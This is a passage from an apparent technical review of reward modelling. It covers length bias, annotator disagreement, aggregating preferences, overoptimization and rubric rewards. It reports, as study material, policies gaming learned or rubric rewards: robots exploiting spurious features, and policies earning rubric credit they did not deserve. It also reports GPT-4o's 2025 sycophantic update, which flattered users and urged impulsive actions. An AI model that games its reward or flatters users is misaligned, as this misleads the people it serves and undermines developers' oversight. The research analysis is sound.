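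The case for these corrections is easy to see in an example from Srivastava and colleagues. A user asks for the fastest way to become an electrician in the US. The preferred answer takes four sentences to name a high-school diploma, an apprenticeship and a licensing exam. The rejected one runs to several hundred words and suggests an electrical engineering degree, online courses and professional networking. A judge who rewards length would choose the second. (It would be a bad answer at any length, since a degree is not the fastest route.)

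Correcting for length can also change which method looks best. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same language model with several reward models and scored the results on AlpacaEval. RRM beat Crome on raw win rate, 79.6% to 78.5%, but Crome led on length-controlled win rate, 59.9% to 56.2%. The researchers also tested ODIN, which separates the reward for quality from the reward for length. Its answers were about half as long as the other methods' answers, and its raw win rate was 38.5%. After the correction, it still trailed the plain reward model, 41.5% to 52.4%. Suppressing length may have removed something the judge favored, though the methods also differ in other ways.

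Whether correcting for length is right depends on why longer answers win. If raters like length for its own sake, removing its effect leaves a better measure of quality. But relevant detail can make an answer both longer and better, and the correction then removes some of the credit for that detail. Suppose raters judge answers only by the number of relevant points, and each point takes 20 words. Length then predicts every choice, and a regression that corrects for it can score an answer with five points no higher than one with two.

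People also differ in how much detail they want. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual annotators' choices in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Verbosity was the most common source of disagreement in both, contributing to 38% and 44% of the cases they coded. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words on factors to consider, and the other was 53 words explaining that it depends on the person. Neither contains an obvious mistake, so the choice depends on what the reader wanted.

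The 60% win rate for longer answers, which looked earlier like a weak general bias, could equally come from a majority who usually want more detail and a minority who usually want less. Crome's list for the global-warming question included both completeness, which favors longer answers, and conciseness, which favors shorter ones. Annotators disagree about how much of one is worth giving up for the other, but Crome's labels give the two the same weight.

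### Refusals and requests for support

Two of Crome's failure cases described earlier, the request for a legal notice about a shared fence and the plea for emotional support, show the same problem with refusals. In both, the benchmark ranks an answer that declines and recommends a professional above one that helps.

Srivastava and colleagues defend the benchmark's choice in the first case by citing the professional and legal risks of giving such advice. The risk is real, since a badly worded notice could make the dispute worse. But the draft came with disclaimers, fence disputes are usually minor, and the user could still take the draft to a lawyer. How much the risk should count depends on the user's means, the local law and the developer's liability, none of which are given in the query.

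The second case is more serious, because the person may be in danger and a chatbot is a poor substitute for care. But being told that no help is available could also do harm. The pair makes the choice harder than it needs to be, since warmth and a referral to a professional are separate attributes and a single answer could offer both. A reward model trained on the benchmark's label might learn to value the referral or to penalize the warmth.

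When annotators disagree about safety-related prompts, language models used as judges tend to favor answers that comply over answers that refuse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested one such judge and found that the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both answers refused, one that encouraged professional help beat one that didn't in 77% of comparisons, while one that flatly said it couldn't comply won only 22%. They then looked for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests and scored by a language model. Of the 50 prompts their method ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's judge preferred compliance in all 21.

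On requests like these, a reward model can gain accuracy on one benchmark by refusing more and on another by refusing less. If Crome's oracle has the same preferences as the judges, it will rate the drafted notice as the better answer, and RewardBench will count that as an error in the list. Which benchmark is right depends on what the assistant is for, and the developer has to decide that.

### How often annotators disagree, and about what

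MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

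Three of the researchers then coded the causes of disagreement in 50 divided pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities of the model | 4% | 4% |
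| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The samples are small, so the exact percentages matter less than the order. Verbosity and format rank high in both columns, and papers on reward models routinely call both spurious. Yet raters oppose each other on these attributes, whereas one would expect them to err mostly in the same direction if the attributes only misled careless raters.

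Ordinary reward models do not detect these disagreements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between the scores for two responses indicates that annotators disagreed about them, on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance. Models that output a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49, including those trained on every annotator's vote instead of the majority's. Their score gaps were therefore generally at least as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Similarly, a language model acting as judge on MultiPref picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that annotators disagreed about and 73% of those they agreed on.

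A list could avoid some of this trouble by keeping to attributes that nearly everyone values. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to rate the importance of various attributes from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness received average ratings of 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting the participant's own values received an average of 54 with a standard deviation of 26, so some people thought it essential and others were against it.

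Even the attributes people agree on are less settled than these averages suggest. The attributes participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular responses. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may explain this. Still, a list of attributes drawn from what people say they value may differ from one inferred from what they choose. PRISM provides little evidence about length, because the models were told to keep their replies to 50 words so that length would not confound the ratings.

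People can also appear to disagree because they are asked to pick a single winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants mark each of three answers to 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted two or more answers, so picking one winner would have discarded the others. For example, someone could defend either 1957 or 1963 as the year Malaysia became independent, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and the larger federation was formed in 1963.

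This figure supports a weaker conclusion than Chua and colleagues draw from it. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each judgment had been random, with an independent 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable, but evidence that they do so from different cultural viewpoints has to come from the written justifications.

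### Dialect and the meaning of "clear"

An attribute can seem uncontroversial until someone has to edit text to fit it. Two of the lists that oracles wrote for Crome include grammar, one for a request to correct a sentence and the other for a request to translate one. If grammar or clarity were on a list for ordinary conversation, the oracle could rewrite a dialect into standard English and label the result as better.

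In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) translated 1,843 RewardBench items into African American Language, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked, and ran 17 reward models on both versions. Accuracy fell for every model, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One item asked for help interpreting blood test results. A reward model preferred the answer that advised seeing a health professional when both answers were in mainstream English, but preferred the one that eagerly offered to read the results when both were in the dialect. This looks like plain error, since the dialect is no reason to be less cautious.

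Given a prompt in African American Language, all 17 reward models scored a reply in mainstream English above the same reply in the dialect. Mire and colleagues describe this as steering users towards mainstream English. But they also cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less trustworthy and less suited to its role when it used the dialect than when it used standard English. A list of causal attributes that rewarded matching the user's dialect could therefore go against the wishes of many of the people it was meant to serve.

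The translations may also have lowered the models' scores for the dialect texts. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, shown without prompts, six of the models scored mainstream English significantly higher and nine scored the dialect higher. A general penalty on the dialect is therefore less certain than the loss of accuracy.

### What a reward model learns from a divided group

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when a reward model trains on the pooled choices of people who want different things. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. Their main theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score function free to take any shape. Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by their Borda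 count,

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A} P(a \succ b),$$

which is the average probability that response $a$ beats another response from the set $\mathcal A$. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

The Borda winner is not always the majority's favourite. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Answer B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most raters prefer A. If C had not been in the data, A would have scored highest.

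The answer that wins most comparisons can also differ from the one with the highest average utility, because comparisons count how many people prefer an answer, not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. To use invented numbers, suppose the information lowers utility by 1 for 80% of users, because it wastes their time, and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. An answer that includes the information then raises average utility by 1.2 but loses four out of five comparisons.

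Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also show that ordinary training ranks responses correctly when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Random mistakes may come close to meeting this condition, but disagreement about an attribute does not, because people depart further from the average, in opposite directions, on responses that contain more of it.

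Average utility isn't obviously the right goal either. It gives great influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. They argue that pooling applies some rule for settling disagreements, whether or not the developer has chosen one.

They also show the effect in a real dataset, where annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness half. A model trained on both halves preferred it 25% of the time, a compromise that was in neither set of instructions.

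The theorem applies less directly to Crome's augmented data, where each edited answer is compared only with its own original and not with a random rival. The 2026 survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* qualifies the comparison with voting more broadly, noting that elections have a fixed set of candidates, while a language model can produce endless variations and changes as developers collect data. Despite these qualifications, the basic difficulty remains that one score has to represent people who disagree.

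### A close division becomes a strong preference

An invented example shows what causal pairs do to a contested attribute. Suppose 60% of people with abdominal pain want an answer to state its uncertainty, and 40% would rather it did not. Each person picks the version they favour 90% of the time. The version that states its uncertainty then wins

$$0.6\times0.9 + 0.4\times0.1 = 0.58$$

of the pooled comparisons, which gives stated uncertainty a weight of $\ln(0.58/0.42) \approx 0.32$. Trained on the majority alone, the reward model would have a weight of 2.20, and on the minority alone, $-2.20$. The pooled weight suits neither group, but it does reflect how close the division is.

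Now the oracle adds stated uncertainty to its list of causal attributes. The pipeline adds as many causal pairs as original comparisons and labels them all the way the majority would choose. The win rate rises to $(0.58+1)/2 = 0.79$ and the weight to 1.32. Without augmentation, about 86% of people would have to want the uncertainty stated for the data to give that weight. The reward model has therefore learned a strong preference, although people are still closely divided.

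The oracle could instead have listed "confidence" as an attribute for the medical question, as both of Crome's oracles did for a reasoning question about a baby dressed in pink, where both recorded answers say that one cannot tell. If its edits then removed the caveats, the win rate would fall to 0.29 and the weight to about $-0.90$. The original comparisons are the same in both cases, so the sign of the weight depends on the oracle.

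Crome's filter makes this worse because it drops the causal pairs whose labels the baseline reward model already predicts confidently. If the baseline reproduces the pooled win rates in this example, the filter keeps causal pairs only for attributes on which fewer than 87.5% of people agree with the label. In practice, the filter would favor divided pairs less reliably, because real baselines are often as confident on them as on pairs people agree about.

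### Telling error from a difference in values

A defender of augmentation could reply that much of this disagreement is error. If annotators misread answers or choose carelessly, using the list to override their choices improves the data. There is good evidence for part of this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases in PRISM where one person had rated nearly the same exchange more than once. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

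The PluriHarms dataset, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts are, shows similar instability. For prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Repeated ratings can help separate error from real division among raters, which pooled comparisons cannot do. The 58% win rate for the divided group in the example above could also come from a group whose members all slightly favour stated uncertainty and choose it 58% of the time. Two randomly chosen people would agree on a pair about 51% of the time in either group. If the same person judged the pair twice, the two choices would match 82% of the time in the divided group but only 51% in the group with a shared slight preference. A developer could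 run this test on a few hundred pairs before putting an attribute on the list.

However, dropping inconsistent annotators can also shift the overall judgments. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This difference may arise partly because a person who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

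Consistency checks also fail to detect when annotators interpret the same word differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent. They could disagree about the plea for support above even if they agreed about what the person needs. The instructions are at fault here, and asking annotators for their reasons would reveal the problem, but ordinary comparisons don't record reasons. As *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out, they also don't record how strong a preference is, or whether annotators are expressing a personal taste or a view of the public good.

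Disagreement caused by missing context needs a different test, which is to add the context and see whether the disagreement shrinks. About a fifth of the divided pairs in both datasets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied involved an underspecified request. In one pair, a user told the model to "pretend you are a postgresql server", which could mean describing the database software or imitating its command line. If the user said which, most annotators would probably agree. Crome assumes that a good answer stays good under a different labeler, which is much more plausible when the query contains this kind of information.

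If people answer consistently, understand the question in the same way and still disagree after seeing the context, they most likely hold different values. This is even more likely if their answers are linked to their backgrounds. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, who split 49% to 48% on whether to keep privileges for the Bumiputera, the country's Malay and indigenous groups. In that survey, 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment, a pattern that indifference or random error would not produce.

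Few preference datasets allow such checks. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges that in its own study of hate-speech labels, with three annotators per item, a two-to-one split may mean that one person misread the text. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis finding that, after 2022, the developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting who their annotators were. It calls for releasing each annotator's labels separately. Without those labels, a developer who adds a contested attribute to the list of causal attributes cannot tell whether the causal pairs correct mistakes or override a minority's judgment.

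## Optimization: how an error in the list reaches the policy

Users see the policy's output, not the reward model's scores. Selecting high-scoring responses, or training the policy to produce them, can turn a small scoring error into a large loss of quality.

### Why the error grows

In the theory section's arithmetic, an omitted attribute has a true weight of 1.39, but ties reduce its learned weight to 0.30. A falsely included attribute has a true weight of 0 and a learned weight of 1.10. Trading one unit of the omitted attribute for one unit of the falsely included one therefore raises the learned reward by 0.80 and lowers the true reward by 1.39. In the abdominal-pain example, this could mean replacing the sentence that expresses doubt with a paragraph of background on digestion.

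This error may rarely change the ranking in ordinary comparisons. If one answer has made the bad trade and the other is more accurate by one unit, with a learned weight of 2 on accuracy, the more accurate answer still scores 1.20 higher. If the two are equally accurate, the worse answer scores 0.80 higher. But once a policy's responses are all about as accurate as it can make them, it can raise its score only through the other attributes, including those that the reward model gets wrong.

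The harm also depends on how the attributes vary together. Suppose each varies among the candidate responses with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of one unit, and the developer keeps the candidate with the highest learned reward. The table gives the average change compared with a random candidate. (The example is invented.)

| Candidates | Learned reward, attributes unrelated | True reward, attributes unrelated | Learned reward, correlation −0.5 | True reward, correlation −0.5 |
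|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.17 | +0.38 | +1.01 | −0.36 |
| 32 | +2.36 | +0.76 | +2.04 | −0.73 |
| 1,000 | +3.70 | +1.19 | +3.19 | −1.14 |

If the attributes are unrelated, selection still improves the responses, because the omitted attribute keeps a positive weight. The improvement is small compared with the 2.88 that the correct weights would have gained with 32 candidates. If the attributes compete, the same reward model makes the responses worse, and increasingly so with more candidates. Gains turn to losses at a correlation of −0.27, which is minus the ratio of the two learned weights. The learned reward rises in every case, so a developer who watches only that number can't tell whether the responses are getting better or worse.

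### When a partial list drives the rest to the floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a more extreme case, in which the reward ignores the omitted attributes completely. They describe each state $s$ of the world by $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U(s)$ increases with each of them. Possible states must satisfy a constraint $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also increases with every attribute, so each attribute uses up some of a shared resource. Each attribute also has a minimum value. An AI agent is given a proxy utility that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and it increases this proxy step by step as far as possible.

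Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest value. If an unmentioned attribute were above its minimum, the robot could increase the proxy by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resource to raise a mentioned one, so the state would not be final.

The lowest value of an attribute might still be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below a given level $u$, however the robot goes about it. First, for every level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that utility must be compact, meaning roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Second, the lowest value of at least one unmentioned attribute must be bad enough. One sufficient condition for compactness is that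 $U$ and $C$ are sums of separate terms for each attribute, the resources needed to add to an attribute never become negligible, and the extra utility per unit of resource falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

They illustrate this with a content recommendation system whose four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 3, 3, 6.4 and 6.4 (values invented here), for a total of 18.8, and cannot fall below zero. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement could first reach 5 for each attribute, which gives the best possible total of 20. It would then continue to 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is 14.1, although the proxy has risen throughout.

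Several of these assumptions are doubtful for a language model trained with Crome. The reward model usually still learns some weight for an omitted attribute from the original comparisons. If it learns a weight of 0.30 for the omitted attribute and 1.10 for the false one, optimization under the same kind of constraint on the two attributes settles at 2.6 units of the omitted attribute and 9.6 of the false one. The true reward is then 3.7, compared with 9.8 for an even split and 0 if the omitted attribute had no weight.

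The attributes of a response also don't have to share a fixed resource. Stating uncertainty takes a few words, and a longer answer can include it as well as more background. Attributes compete when length is limited, or when the list contains something that opposes the omitted attribute, as "confidence" opposes stated uncertainty. The theorem also assumes that more of each attribute is always better, which isn't true of disclaimers, and that optimization runs to completion, whereas developers usually stop early.

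A falsely included attribute does more harm than the theorem suggests. In the recommendation example, the listed attributes have real value, so optimization helps at first, whereas resources spent on a worthless attribute are wasted from the first step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related error. In its example, a proxy attaches a small reward to an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real goal. A policy that maximizes the average proxy reward stays at the instrumental goal. Length could be such a goal, as a means to completeness, but the example depends on a long wait after the real goal, and a single response involves no such wait.

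Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a small amount of optimization can be safe with an incomplete list. If the proxy contains the attributes with the most utility per unit of resource in the current state, and the robot doesn't waste resources, then small gains in the proxy also increase true utility. The human has to change the proxy as the state changes, because other attributes become more urgent.

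### Accurate reward models and bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how well accuracy on comparisons predicts a policy's behavior. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories using a known true reward and trained a small neural network to learn a reward from these pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

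| Task | Learned reward's test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward scored the bad policies above the good ones, so poor optimization does not explain the failures. On the reaching task, the bad policies scored 45.0 and the good ones 3.4. The arm folded up and spun because high joint speed had correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data. Removing the irrelevant features from the reward model's input improved performance sharply.

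The feeding robot failed because of a feature that did matter. In nearly all the training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further back also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further back, and the policy moved it past the mouth and behind the person's head. If the training answers contain few caveats, Crome's one-directional labels could likewise teach a reward model to value caveats without teaching it when an answer has too many.

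Tien and colleagues tested something closer to an omission by hiding the food from the reward model. The feeding policy's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward with the same information missing still succeeded 99% of the time, so the failure came from the learned reward. Hiding the food is more severe than omitting an attribute from Crome's list, because Crome's reward model still receives the sentence about uncertainty as input even if no causal pair varies it.

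The scratching task provides some evidence that explicitly naming a true attribute can help. More data and a larger reward model didn't solve the task, but adding a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch improved performance greatly. The reward model already had the low-level information but had failed to combine it.

Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. Their small robot-control networks may fail more easily than reward models built on pretrained language models, but high test accuracy can probably be misleading for both. A good RewardBench score is therefore limited evidence that a policy can safely optimize a reward model.

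### Overoptimization in language models

The standard experiment on language models is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. As they optimized a policy against a proxy, the policy's gold score first rose and then fell.

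They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from where it started. For best-of-N selection, this is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

or about 2.5 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) for $N = 32$ and 10 for $N = 60{,}000$, the largest they tried. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score for best-of-N followed

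$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and data. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward always rises with the proxy, but more slowly. The unrelated attributes in the table above behave the same way. The fall requires another kind of error, which a wrong attribute list could introduce by pushing many labels in the same direction.

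Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Tien and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, and their policies did even worse with it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that they lead to overoptimization too. Correcting for length did not remove it and may have worsened it, so fixing one known bias does not necessarily make further optimization safe.

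Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their model, the gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards, and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise this limit and may do harm. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 candidates per prompt fit the predicted dependence on data well, though Aouad and colleagues have yet to test it with human preferences or by training a policy.

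Extra data raises the limit very slowly. If every pair that Crome adds were an ordinary comparison with a correct label, going from 60,000 pairs to 210,000 would raise the limit by only about 5% at $p = 1$. Most of augmentation's value would therefore have to come from the kind of pairs it adds. The gold reward supplies every label in this model, so the limit doesn't account for labels that are wrong because the list is wrong. Adding causal pairs for a worthless attribute to this setup would show how much sooner they make the gold score peak.

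### Crome's policies

The policy results for Crome are mostly good, even though its lists are imperfect. Srivastava and colleagues drew several responses to each RewardBench prompt, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and used GPT-4 to judge which selection was better. With 4 candidates, Crome's selection won 28% of the comparisons with the plain reward model's and lost 14%, and the rest were ties. With 32 candidates, it won 45% and lost 22%. The results against RRM were nearly identical.

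Crome won about two thirds of the decided comparisons at every number of candidates tested. If errors in the list had begun to dominate, that share should have fallen as the number of candidates grew. The larger margin at 32 candidates comes from fewer ties, probably because two reward models are less likely to choose the same response when there are more to choose from.

On WildGuardTest, which measures how often harmful prompts succeed in getting harmful answers, selection with Crome gave a lower success rate than selection with the plain model or RRM. The difference was 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points with 2 candidates and 2.3 to 2.7 with 32. All three refused harmless requests about equally often. Crome also had a consistent lead with up to 16 candidates on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The GSM8K result depends much less on a judge's taste because the problems have known answers.

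For the AlpacaEval comparison described earlier, which Crome led once length was controlled for, Srivastava and colleagues used each reward model to label a policy's own responses and then trained the policy on them with DPO. The policy trained with Crome gave answers about 4% shorter than the policy trained with the plain reward model and 9% shorter than the one trained with RRM. If the lists had included length under other names, we would expect its answers to be longer.

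These results are good evidence that an imperfect list can be better than none, at least under mild optimization. Selecting the best of 32 responses moves the policy by only 2.5 nats, a quarter of the range that Gao and colleagues explored, and can only return responses that the original policy wrote. DPO can produce responses that the original policy would not have written, but its objective discourages large departures from that policy. Longer reinforcement learning could find responses that trade one attribute for another in ways that are rare among 32 ordinary samples.

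Another limitation is that language models judged both the best-of-N and the AlpacaEval comparisons. If the judge shares the oracle's omissions, a policy could stop expressing doubt without losing any comparisons. Having doctors judge medical answers produced with and without stated uncertainty on the list would test this directly.

### When the list itself is the reward

Many developers now skip the comparisons and use a rubric as the reward. For each prompt, a language model applies the rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the response meets:

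$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

with $s_i = 1$ if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. This is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model than Crome is, because a quality that no criterion covers has no weight at all.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a rubric-based reward can fail. The checking model may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more reliable GPT-OSS-120B as the checker. A panel of three stronger models then graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

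With the weak checker, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria that the policy had newly earned credit for were rejected by the whole panel. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%. The weak checker often accepted half of a two-part requirement, or credited a claim that the response only implied. With the strong checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

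A better checker did not solve the second problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges who compared the responses without the rubric preferred the original model. The policy had improved mainly on completeness and on criteria about whether something is present, but had become worse in factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. One would expect this pattern from an incomplete list, although Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence on the cause as correlational.

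The judges without a rubric were language models, and their preferences aren't ground truth. But language models usually favor longer answers, so the fact that they preferred the original model to a policy that wrote longer responses is fairly persuasive. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the strong checker kept improving until the end of training. However, HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and may reward the presence of content more than it penalizes padding.

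Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no panel. It measures how much the policy's responses would change if the policy were given the rubric, and its correlations with the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training against a weak checker. It would be less useful against an omission, because the panel's score comes from the same rubric.

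Even a complete list can fail if a response can make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this weakness in the weighted sum. Suppose a rubric for the abdominal-pain question gives 5 points for advising an urgent examination and 2 points each for naming appendicitis, naming other causes, describing the usual tests and suggesting ways to ease the pain. A response that does everything except advise an examination scores 8 out of 13, while one that only names appendicitis and advises an examination scores 7. The policy learns to give the more dangerous answer, even though the most important criterion was on the list and had the largest weight.

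In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give no reward to a response that fails an essential criterion, so the policy can't make up for that failure by meeting other criteria. But a response that never mentions uncertainty still loses nothing if the rubric doesn't ask for it. They also explain that rubric faults are more serious in training, where the policy has an incentive to produce more responses that benefit from a systematic mistake, than in an evaluation, where a mistake in applying the rubric adds noise to a fixed set of responses.

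A rubric can also check the literal content of a request but miss its purpose. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to "improve my Spanish". A rubric based only on these words rewards lists of beginner vocabulary, regardless of the level the context suggests. The paper's rubric writers therefore read several responses and restate the user's intent before writing criteria.

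### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that had been trained with a poorly chosen reward signal. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a partial explanation. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Similarly, in the worked weights, a new training signal weakens an attribute that nobody meant to change.

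The comparison is limited because OpenAI did not test counterfactual augmentation, and its account does not involve a list of causal attributes. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, and called its explanation an "early assessment", so the ratings may have contributed less than they seem to have.

Agreeableness is also partly a contested attribute, since some users want encouragement and others want criticism. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, notes that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". But reinforcing a distressed person's harmful beliefs is more than a matter of taste, and a thumbs-up records only how the user felt at the time.

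OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users.

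## Tests of methods that rely less on a fixed list

Like OpenAI's release checks, an attribute list covers only what its writer thought of. Several newer methods drop the list or rely on it less, and use some other signal of quality. Most can only reduce the harm from a wrong list. To learn that the list is wrong, a developer needs a fresh judgment from outside the training data.

### CausalRM: the rater's choice decides what is causal

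*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* introduces CausalRM, which uses no list of attributes and no edited responses. A language model turns the query and response into a long vector, $h$. An encoder compresses $h$ into a causal code of 128 numbers and a non-causal code of 512, and CausalRM computes the reward from the causal code alone. During training, a decoder rebuilds $h$ from both codes, so information left out of one tends to end up in the other. An adversary is trained to predict the rater's choice from the non-causal code, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. Penalties also limit how much information each code can carry.

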